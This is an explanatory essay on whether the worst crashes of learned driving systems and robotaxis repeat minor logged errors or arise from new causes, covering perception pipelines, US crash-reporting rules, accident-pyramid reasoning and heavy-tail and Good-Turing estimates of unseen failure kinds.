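# Are the worst failures of learned driving systems new, or larger versions of minor errors?

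## What are learned driving systems, and what records do they leave?

A learned driving system is software that steers and brakes a vehicle on public roads, using machine learning to identify what is around the vehicle and predict what will happen next. Engineers run a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on a very large collection of labeled street scenes, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's output matches the labels. The network learns what a pedestrian looks like from these examples, not from a written description. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, use this kind of software. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s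 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. Millions of private cars have driver assistance, a related but more limited kind of software that needs a human to keep watch.

People have died in crashes involving both kinds, and a natural question is whether earlier, smaller mishaps had already exposed the fault. Answering it requires some knowledge of how the software works, and more knowledge of which mishaps people record.

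### From sensor to brake

Suppose a robotaxi is driving behind a long city bus with a flexible joint in the middle. Its cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) send new readings many times a second. In the classic design, the software processes these readings in steps. Detection groups the pixels and laser points that belong to one object and puts a box around them. Classification labels the box "bus". Tracking matches the box to the one from a fraction of a second earlier, building a history that gives the bus's speed and heading. Path prediction extends that history a few seconds ahead to predict that the bus will probably keep to its lane or slow for a stop. Planning chooses a path and speed for the robotaxi that stay clear of the predicted paths, and a controller converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure.

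Neural networks nearly always do the detecting and classifying, and usually the path prediction too. Tracking tends to mix learned matching with older hand-written geometry. For a long time, planning consisted mostly of written rules (keep this gap, stop at this line) and a search for the path that scored best on criteria engineers had set. Learned planners have been taking over more of that work. The controller at the end uses ordinary control engineering.

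Each step works on the output of the one before, so an early error can affect braking. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi's collision with an articulated bus. The robotaxi had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept the front half and ignored the rear half, which the robotaxi then hit. Classification instability, the repeated relabeling of the same object, can cause similar failures because an object's predicted path depends on how the software classifies it.

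The written parts of a driving system fail differently from the learned parts. Koopman and Widen also mention the recall of a system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars were working as programmed. In October 2021, a test car of the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly paper, a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a mismatch in the car's location. That error shut off the automated driving, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An engineer can find faults like these in the code and correct them permanently. An error in a trained network can't be traced to a particular piece of code, so the usual remedy is to train the network on more examples of the troublesome kind and then test whether the error has gone.

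Since about 2023, several developers have been merging these steps into an end-to-end network, which takes in sensor data and puts out a path, or even the steering and braking commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, described a single network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Some developers keep intermediate outputs, such as boxes and labels, or a hand-written safety check after the network. In the bus case, an investigator can identify the step at which the rear half disappeared and then search older logs for the same error. Without intermediate outputs, it is harder to establish that a trivial failure and a fatal one came from the same error.

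### Who is supposed to be watching

The usual scale for classifying these systems comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, bases its rules on it. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, while the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged". Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, which count as driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do all of the driving within set conditions. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the people on board are passengers. A Level 5 system would work everywhere. The category depends on the intended finished product, so a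 prototype robotaxi with a test driver still counts as an automated driving system.

The set conditions, called the operating domain, are the places, road types, speeds and weather in which a system may drive. With driver assistance, staying inside the domain is largely up to the driver. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to enforce the limit itself, which includes refusing a trip that would leave the domain and responding safely when conditions change without warning, such as when fog forms.

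A supervising driver also changes what we can learn about the software from a crash. A crash under driver assistance usually takes two failures: the software makes an error, and the driver fails to catch it. If the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and drivers miss a share *m* of them, the crash rate is about *e* × *m*. For example, if one car makes 100 errors per million miles and its driver catches 99 of them, it will crash about as often as a driverless car that makes one error per million miles. Crash statistics alone wouldn't show that the first car's software makes 100 times as many errors.

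Drivers also filter out errors unevenly. They probably catch slow and visible errors more often than sudden ones, and an alert driver catches more than one who has grown inattentive after months of smooth driving. The errors that end in crashes may therefore look stranger and more violent than the system's usual errors, and an observer who sees only the crashes could mistake a familiar error for a new one. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Koopman and Widen cite an investigation into at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, involving 15 injuries and one death, that ended in a recall without identifying a specific, reproducible defect in the car's behavior. The common theme was that the system worked outside its operating domain and did too little to keep drivers attentive. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no such filter apart from the reactions of other people on the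 road, so its crash record is a more direct sample of the software's errors.

### What gets written down

The minor-event record, meaning everything logged short of serious harm, is split among federal agencies, state agencies and the companies.

The broadest public piece comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which obliges named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. An incident qualifies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The window matters, since software that shuts down just before impact, as Pony.ai's did, would otherwise drop out of the count. These thresholds have applied since June 16, 2025:

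| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Monthly report | No report |
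| Lesser damage, where another vehicle struck it | No report | No report |
| Near-miss without contact | No report | No report |

When the order began in 2021, NHTSA required reports of every automated-driving crash with an injury or any property damage. The federal record no longer includes a light bump from behind. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA turned down requests to add near-misses and mileage. It argued that near-miss reports would burden the companies and that, in its experience, reports of "fender bender" incidents were less likely to give it something to act on. That may well be right for finding defects quickly, but leaving out these minor incidents removes part of the evidence for testing whether small errors precede large ones.

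The driver-assistance half of the data has larger gaps. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a maker may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A maker whose cars transmit crash data may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not, regardless of how good its software is. The reports don't include mileage, so they give crash counts but not rates. Companies may also ask to redact three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. The last two would be the most useful to an outsider trying to classify the failure.

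For years, California collected reports of smaller incidents. Companies testing there had to report any collision with damage, injury or death within ten days, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 such reports by January 9 (California DMV, 2026). Test companies also filed yearly disengagement reports, which listed each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. No other public record came closer to a log of near-misses. The disengagement reports still left out cars under a commercial deployment permit, testing on private roads or in other states, simulation, and every system below Level 3 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

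In April 2026 the California DMV dropped these reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since companies had to list routine and precautionary takeovers along with the dangerous ones. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the replacements. From August 2026, test fleets report monthly on mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a live lane and a human has to move it. Deployed fleets report quarterly on the same items except hard braking. Since July, police can also issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV.

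The new categories are more precise but narrower. A braking event counts when a car slows at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This excludes city streets with lower limits, as well as deployed robotaxis. A system failure means a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. If the software misjudges a cyclist's path while every component is working, and the test driver takes the wheel, it is doubtful whether the company still has to report the takeover.

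Owners can complain directly to NHTSA, which uses their complaints in choosing what to investigate. For driver assistance, these complaints are the main public source on near-misses and odd behavior that ended without a crash. But owners report symptoms, such as phantom braking, when the car brakes for a hazard that is not there. They cannot see which step in the chain went wrong, and the number of complaints probably depends on press coverage as well as on faults.

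Recall filings provide better information about causes. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, and the filing can be detailed enough to identify the error, as with Pony.ai's rounding fault, which led to a recall of three vehicles. But a filing exists only after someone has decided that there is a defect, and Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA looks for a specific issue that it can associate with a pattern of losses. A failure that repeats is more likely to be judged a defect than one that happens once, so recall filings probably overrepresent familiar failures.

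Everything else is in company logs. A robotaxi records its sensor data and the boxes, labels and predictions its software produces, so its operator can in principle look up every near-miss. Outsiders see what the company publishes or what regulators and investigators obtain from it, so they depend on the company's candor. In 2023, California withdrew the robotaxi company Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the worst part. The California State Assembly paper repeats those claims.

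### What a clean record is worth

The idea that minor accidents give warning of major ones comes from factory safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury there were about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. This roughly steady ratio is known as the accident pyramid, and many safety managers concluded from it that preventing minor accidents would also reduce major ones. Robotaxi crashes follow a roughly similar pattern. Among the injury crashes that automated-driving companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, the California State Assembly paper counts 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones, as well as two deaths. This pattern alone does not show that minor and fatal crashes have the same causes. If there are many causes and each is rare, the minor crashes may involve few of the causes that matter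 in the worst ones.

Any failure of a driving system has a trigger, the situation on the road that sets it off, and an error, which is what the system gets wrong inside. The continuity thesis holds that the worst failures are recorded minor errors that happened to meet higher speed or a more vulnerable person. The novelty thesis holds that the worst failures arise from triggers or errors absent from the minor-event record. (What should count as absent, when no two crashes are identical, needs a test of its own.)

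Suppose a fleet has driven for a year with almost no minor collisions. This clean record (*C*) is evidence against a hidden, catastrophic fault (*F*) only to the extent that a fleet with such a fault would probably have had more of them. Observing *C* multiplies the odds of *F* by P(*C* | *F*) / P(*C* | no *F*). On the continuity thesis, this factor is small because a fault that can kill would already have caused minor collisions. On the novelty thesis, the fault need not cause minor collisions first, so the factor is close to one and the clean record barely changes the odds.

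Regulators will have to take some position on this question. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for automated driving systems. Regulators could track outcomes under either thesis, but they could predict the worst crashes from minor ones only to the extent that the continuity thesis is true.

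## What makes a failure new rather than a larger version of an old one?

A severe crash can be new in one respect and familiar in the others. Its trigger may have turned up in dozens of logged scrapes, while the error inside the software had never happened before. To sort this out, we can put four questions to any severe crash, each time comparing it with the minor-event record as it stood the day before:

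1. **Was the trigger on record?** Had each condition that set off the failure already played a part in some logged minor event?
2. **Was the error on record?** Had the system already made this mistake, under any conditions?
3. **Was their combination on record?** Had those conditions and that error already come together in a single event?
4. **Was only the exposure different?** Did the crash differ from that earlier event just in speed, and in who or what was in the way?

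A crash supports the continuity thesis only if the answer to all four questions is yes, and the novelty thesis only if its trigger or error had not been recorded before. In some crashes, every element had been recorded before, but never together. These should be counted separately because they may be common, and assigning them to either side could settle the dispute by definition.

### A pole, a scrape and a person

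Suppose a robotaxi is driving through a parking lot at 5 mph, and its software places a thin steel pole on the right 30 centimeters farther away than it is. The car steers into a gap that is too narrow and scrapes its door. Later, the same software makes the same 30-centimeter error about a pole on a street, at 35 mph, and the car hits both the pole and a person standing beside it.

The thin pole was on record, and so was the misplacement, and they had occurred together in the parking lot. What changed was the speed and the person. At seven times the speed the car carried 49 times the kinetic energy, since energy rises with the square of speed. This is a pure case of continuity, but small changes to the story alter the answers:

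| The second crash | Trigger on record? | Error on record? | Combination on record? | Only exposure different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error, higher speed, a person present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The error needs low sun as well, and low sun had earlier caused phantom braking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The error needs low sun as well, and no logged event involved low sun | No | Yes | No | No |
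| The software places the pole correctly but takes the person leaning on it for part of the pole; earlier events involved poles and pedestrians | Yes | No | No | No |

Exposure is the hardest of the four to judge because speed and people can also act as triggers. At 35 mph the software has to locate the pole from farther away, with fewer laser points on it, and a person standing close by may blur its outline. The scrape and the crash would then have different triggers, even though they look alike. The company could check by replaying the sensor recording in simulation at a lower speed and without the person. If the 30-centimeter error remains, only the exposure was different.

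Some crashes also involve more than one error. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a car following a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can barely detect the ice, so the car doesn't increase its distance. When the ice falls, the evasive maneuver its designers specified is inadequate. If earlier records held only cases of following too closely, they would cover the first of these errors but not the second.

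### How finely to describe a crash

Whether a crash counts as new depends on how finely we describe it. If we call every crash a "perception error", none is new. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish three levels of description. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "car passes a roadside pole". A logical scenario gives ranges for quantities such as speed and distance, and a concrete scenario gives every quantity an exact value. No two crashes match at the concrete level, so every crash is new there. Newness also depends on the level of detail when we classify crashes by what triggered them. The database in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) narrows from environmental conditions to weather, then snow, then heavy snow. If the only snow crashes on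 record happened in light snow, a crash in heavy snow is new at the most specific level but not one level up, where both count as snow.

Whether serious and minor failures appear to have the same causes can depend on how finely the causes are sorted. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) tested whether near misses and serious accidents at one British train company had the same causes. Wright coded 750 causes for 240 incidents, of which 17 involved death or injury, 25 involved damage and 198 were near misses. When the causes were sorted into four broad groups, their proportions showed no significant difference between the three levels of severity. When they were sorted into 21 narrower types, three types differed: errors of knowledge, training and procedures. Training, for example, accounted for six of the 78 causes behind deaths and injuries but only four of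 the 572 behind near misses.

The same incidents clearly supported continuity at one level, but only with qualifications at another. Wright points out that the differences may not be real, because managers investigated the serious accidents in depth, while most near misses came from drivers' own confidential reports. But 17 serious incidents are too few to reveal modest differences, so the 18 types that showed no difference are not strong evidence of sameness.

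A workable rule is to treat two failures as the same if a successful repair of the first error would also have prevented the second. The repair has to be aimed at the error, since halving every car's speed would prevent nearly every failure. Teaching the software to place thin poles correctly would have prevented the 35 mph crash, even if the second pole was painted green and the street was wet. The rule requires a successful repair because retraining can fail. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. A car passing a stopped bus after such an attempt is still an old failure.

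### New to whom?

In machine learning, "new" usually means new to the software. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines difficult cases by their distance from the training data. Either an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, or the objects are familiar but the whole sensor input has shifted, as it might in fog. Koopman also measures novelty against training data, and notes that ordinary things can be missing from it, such as construction vests if the training fleet avoided construction zones.

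Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake an autonomous vehicle makes is by definition an edge case, something its training underrepresented. This definition is useful for engineers, but it can't decide between the two theses, because it would make a 5 mph scrape as much of an edge case as a fatal crash. The novelty thesis requires severe failures to differ from minor ones, so it has to be about the record of failures, not the training set.

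Whether a failure is new also depends on whose record it is compared with. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts extreme surprises, or "black swans", into unknown unknowns, events that others knew about but we did not, and events that people had judged too improbable to matter. A robotaxi company's first collision with a fire hose might belong to the second group if a competitor had already logged several. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) would reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns because they think the broader use leads to poor risk management. For driving systems, it seems fairest to judge novelty against everything logged about the same system, including the company's private logs, and to state separately whether the rest of the industry had seen the failure.

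### Hindsight and missing entries

After a crash, people have reasons to find it either unprecedented or obvious. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, Paté-Cornell (2012) complains that government and industry have used both terms as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. A black swan represents uncertainty from missing knowledge, while a perfect storm represents uncertainty from chance. In the terms used here, a black swan resembles a trigger or error that was never on record, and a perfect storm resembles familiar elements combining for the first time.

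Investigators can also wrongly class a failure as old if they search millions of miles of logs after a death, find something vaguely similar, and call it a warning. They can guard against this by fixing the categories before they search. They can also include some harmless drives as a control, without telling the searchers which drives ended in a crash. If the searchers find "precursors" to the harmless drives just as often, the match means little.

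An error can also be missing from the record because nobody wrote it down. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that loses the car ahead for one frame because of glare, after which the tracking software fills the gap. A passenger or regulator would notice nothing. If an error has occurred *n* times and each occurrence has a chance *q* of being recorded, the chance that none were recorded is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 20 occurrences and a 5% chance of recording each, a fairly common error would look new about 36% of the time. A judgment that a failure is new is therefore provisional if it rests on public data alone.

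### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has its own way of separating familiar dangers from unfamiliar ones in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken (ISO, 2022). Its terms are close to the ones used here. A "triggering condition" activates a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor classification is the insufficiency. An error, as the word is used here, is one occasion when a lasting weakness of this kind shows.

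*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarizes how the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and modify the system until the risk is acceptable. They must also show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a few unknown scenarios could account for most of the risk.

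This division differs from the four questions in two ways. First, "known" covers anything the developers have worked out, by any means. If an engineer thinks of low sun on thin poles, that scenario is known, even if no car has ever touched a pole. A later death in low sun would then fall under a known scenario in ISO 21448 but have no precedent in the record of minor events.

Second, a scenario gets a single label. Zhang and colleagues explain that a dangerous scenario can be unknown because of its trigger, because of the traffic situation that turns the hazard into harm, or because known factors combine in an unknown way. The person beside the pole could be enough to make the scenario unknown, although the company had already logged both the trigger and the error. A crash that fits the continuity thesis could therefore fall in the unknown area. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) makes new triggers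 harder to distinguish from new combinations, because it defines a triggering condition as itself a combination of conditions. A new mixture of rain, glare and a dark coat would then count as a new trigger. Under the four questions, it counts as a new combination if each condition was already on record.

ISO 21448 does separate the chance of meeting a trigger from the exposure, though Putze and colleagues found the wording defective. The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", on which its other definitions depend, and it borrows a definition of exposure written for component failures. The separation matters because the two are often linked, and Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard obliges developers to allow for this. Write *T* for the trigger, *E* for the error and *X* for dangerous exposure. The chance of a severe failure is then

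P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) × P(*X* | *T*, *E*).

A stopped school bus may confuse the software, and it also brings children into the road, so the last factor is high. Errors around school buses might produce only a few scrapes for each serious injury, while errors around parking-lot poles produce thousands. If so, the continuity thesis could still hold, but the accident pyramid's ratio of minor to serious accidents would vary with the type of error.

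### Who leans which way

Few people have defended either thesis in its pure form. Koopman comes closest to the novelty thesis. He argues that rare hazards may be so numerous that together they make up a large share of the risk. He also argues that familiar objects can combine in ways that cause new mistakes. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay put until the worker turns it to "slow". Logged errors with each object separately would give little warning of a mistake over the combination. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise describes corner cases as several normal conditions that coincide, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking.

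Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that collecting edge cases doesn't work well because "you're always encountering new situations". His claim is about what cars meet on the road, and it would support the view that the worst failures are new only if those situations also caused the worst crashes. Cruise went further after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. According to Koopman and Widen, it tried to portray the event as a freak accident that no one could have foreseen, an explanation in which the company had an obvious interest.

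Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is still a safety problem even if it hurts nobody, and that companies should fix an edge case the first time they see it. This practical advice partly supports the opposite view, because it is most valuable if minor events do give warning of severe ones.

The continuity thesis has its strongest support among accident researchers outside the car industry. Heinrich claimed that accidents of every severity had the same causes, as well as occurring in a steady ratio. The best argument for shared causes is that an error often happens before, and independently of, whatever determines how much harm it does. Whether someone is standing beside the pole usually has nothing to do with why the software misplaced it, so an error that sometimes kills should much more often cause only minor damage. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen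 and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways, using data on trains that had passed a red signal. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) describes the idea more broadly as a similarity between whole networks of contributing factors.

But Wright reports that the 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book rejected the idea as a confusion between the causes of severity and the causes of frequency. The rail studies also deal largely with mistakes by people and organizations, and a neural network's mistakes might be distributed quite differently.

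The closest evidence from the roads that the worst failures are larger versions of minor errors is that some severe crashes repeat. Koopman and Widen describe one driver-assistance system that kept hitting stopped vehicles and crossing trucks, with several deaths. The later crashes were not new, but the repetition doesn't show that minor events had given warning of the first.

### What would count against each thesis

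Suppose investigators use the repair rule to sort all of a system's failures into types. If the continuity thesis is right, nearly all severe crashes should belong to types for which at least one minor event was logged before the first severe crash. If the novelty thesis is right, a large share should belong to types with no such earlier event.

Strong evidence against the novelty thesis would therefore be people repeatedly finding the same trigger and error in earlier minor events when they searched complete company logs without knowing which drives had ended badly. Successful forecasts would be even stronger evidence, for example if the error types that cause the most scrapes per mile, adjusted for exposure, went on to cause the most deaths. A company's statement that a crash was unprecedented would be weak evidence either way unless outsiders could search the logs.

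Severe crashes would count against the view that the worst failures are larger versions of minor errors if complete logs contained no similar minor errors, even when similarity was defined broadly. So would replays in which the error disappeared once engineers removed a condition that had been absent from every minor event. The absence of similar errors from a public database would be much weaker evidence, particularly for driver assistance, where errors that drivers catch often go unlogged.

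## How much can a record of minor events miss if rare causes are many?

Even a log of every scrape and near-miss covers only the miles a fleet has already driven, so a severe crash may have no match in the log because its cause had not come up before. How often we should expect this depends on how many causes there are, how rare each one is, and how likely each is to do serious harm when it occurs. A cause here means a trigger together with the error it sets off, and the repair rule determines whether two failures share a cause.

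### Many rare causes or a few enormous losses

The phrase "heavy tail" has two meanings, and writers on driving often switch between them. In statistics it usually describes sizes. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, quotes the observation that the top 1% of a population owns 40% of the wealth. If losses follow this pattern, one huge loss can exceed all the others combined, and the average over the years before it is a poor guide.

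In discussions of self-driving cars, the phrase more often refers to the number of causes, as in Koopman's argument that rare hazards add up. Even if every crash did the same damage, a record could still miss most of the causes.

Koopman introduces the subject with the Powerball lottery, whose grand prize has odds of about 1 in 292 million. A sample of a million tickets will almost certainly not include a winner. But the grand prize is a single enormous outcome listed in the rules. A heavy tail of causes is more like a lottery with 100,000 modest prizes that nobody has listed.

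Enormous losses are compatible with the continuity thesis, since a familiar braking error might dent bumpers for years and then happen at a crowded crosswalk. A large number of rare causes favors the novelty thesis, because most of them have not yet appeared in any log. The number of people within reach roughly limits the damage from one car crash, though a fault that struck a whole fleet at once would be an exception. For single crashes, the number of causes therefore probably matters more than the size of the losses.

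### Koopman's testing ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds where a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In both worlds, a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise it finds.

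If the encounters are independent, a kind that turns up *k* times on average has a chance of e⁻ᵏ of never turning up. In the first world *k* is 10, so the chance of missing any given kind is about 1 in 22,000. The company has almost certainly met all 100 kinds, so no surprises remain if its repairs work.

In the second world, *k* is 0.01. The chance of meeting a given kind at least once is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or just under 1%, so the company finds about 995 of the 100,000 kinds. Each kind accounts for an equal share of the risk, so repairing those 995 lowers the rate from 1 surprise per million miles to about 0.99, or one every 1.01 million miles.

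| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Average encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds found | All 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

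More generally, if *N* equally common kinds of cause produce surprises at a total rate *r*, then driving *m* miles and fixing every cause found reduces the rate to *r* × e^(−*rm*/*N*). Halving the rate takes 69 million miles in the first world and 69 billion in the second.

A real fleet would presumably face both common and rare kinds of surprises. If 100 common kinds caused 90% of the surprises and 100,000 rare kinds caused the other 10%, the first billion miles of testing and repair would make the car about ten times safer, but the second billion would improve it by only about 0.1%. Koopman calls this the heavy tail testing ceiling. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety, and that cars will also need a way to notice unfamiliar situations. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving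 Car Deployment* (2020) applies the point to ISO 21448. If hazards have a heavy tail of rare triggers, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost more than any company could afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggested that the car was ready.

The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Neural networks often generalize, so training on one kind might also fix 99 similar ones. Those 100 kinds would then count as one, and the 100,000 kinds would shrink to 1,000, each turning up once per billion miles. A billion test miles would expose about 63% of them, and the repaired car would travel 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. Repairs can also fail, as the retraining for school buses did, and failures would shorten that distance. The result therefore depends as much on how many kinds a typical repair removes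 as on how many kinds there are.

In the second world, a severe crash after a billion miles would have a 99% chance of being the first of its kind, and so would a scraped door, because a heavy tail of causes makes failures of every severity new. The worst failures would be new more often than minor ones only if the rare causes were also more dangerous.

### The accident pyramid as a mixture

The ratio of minor to serious accidents in the accident pyramid is an average over causes. Write *fᵢ* for the number of times cause *i* occurs per million miles, and *sᵢ* for the chance that an occurrence is severe. Then

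severe events per million miles = Σ *fᵢsᵢ*

minor events per million miles = Σ *fᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*).

The ratio between these two sums holds steady only while the mix of causes does.

In a hypothetical fleet, events have just two causes. Cause A, which might be misjudging the distance to a pole, occurs 10 times per million miles and is severe 1 time in 10,000. Cause B occurs 0.01 times per million miles and is severe 1 time in 2. A produces 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 severe events per million miles, and B produces 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. B therefore accounts for about one event in a thousand but five sixths of the severe ones.

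After 10 million miles, the company would have logged about 100 events from cause A. It should expect only 0.1 events from cause B, and the chance of having seen none is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. Even if its engineers knew exactly how often A turns severe, they would forecast one severe crash per billion miles, when the true rate is one per 167 million.

The company then improves its handling of poles and halves cause A. Its minor events fall by half, but its severe events fall by only 8%. Halving cause B instead would have cut severe events by 42% and left the minor-event count almost unchanged.

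| | Minor events per billion miles | Severe events per billion miles | Minor events per severe event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | About 10,000 | 6 | About 1,670 |
| Cause A halved | About 5,000 | 5.5 | About 910 |
| Cause B halved | About 10,000 | 3.5 | About 2,860 |

These numbers are invented, and different ones would support continuity. If B were severe 1 time in 10,000, like A, it would add almost nothing to the severe total, and the minor-event record would be a good guide to severe failures. All three mixes in the table produce a pyramid, so we can't tell from the shape which mix produced it.

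Mature fleets may have causes like B, because engineers notice causes that are both common and dangerous and fix them first. The remaining causes will tend to be either common and mild or rare and dangerous. If so, minor events would become a worse guide to severe ones as the product improved.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a severe crash comes without warning, meaning with no earlier minor event from the same cause. If the crash happens after *t* million miles, that chance is e^(−*f*(1 − *s*)*t*). At 10 million miles, it is practically zero for cause A and 95% for cause B.

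Fleets are now much larger than that. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September. Over that distance, the chance that a severe crash from cause B had no minor forerunner would drop to 26%. But if the company logged only one in 20 minor events, the chance that the crash had no logged forerunner would go back up to 93%.

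### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody knows how many kinds of failure are still missing from a log, but how often each recorded kind has occurred gives some indication. If most have occurred many times, the company has probably seen most of the kinds that exist, but if most have occurred only once, there are probably many more to come.

The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at roughly *f₁*/*n*, where *n* is the number of events in the log and *f₁* is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. One way to see why is to compare each event in the log with all the others. Its kind would be new to them only if it was the sole event of that kind, which is true of *f₁* of the *n* events.

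Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing by Marcel Böhme. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme treats each distinct behavior of a program as a species and each test as a captured animal.

The estimate works very well in Koopman's two worlds. In the first, hardly any kind of surprise turns up only once in a billion miles, so the estimated chance of something new is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. The company could tell which world it was in without knowing how many kinds existed.

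Böhme also gives formulas for predicting future discoveries. If *f₂* kinds have occurred exactly twice, the number of undiscovered kinds is roughly *f₁*²/(2*f₂*). For example, a log of 400 events might contain 60 kinds seen once and 30 seen twice. The chance that the next event is of a new kind would be 15%, and about 60 kinds would remain undiscovered. The company should expect to find about 38 of them over the next 400 events, by which point the chance of a new kind should fall to between 5% and 6%.

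The forecast of how many kinds remain undiscovered becomes unreliable when few kinds have repeated. In Koopman's second world, the company would find only about five kinds that had occurred twice. Chance could easily make that two or eight, and the formula would then give about 245,000 or 61,000 undiscovered kinds. The true number is about 99,000.

A bigger problem is that the estimate ignores how harmful each event is. In the two-cause fleet, all 100 logged events would probably come from cause A, so the estimated chance of a new cause would be zero. The true chance is one in a thousand. The numerical error is small, but the missed cause accounts for five sixths of the severe risk.

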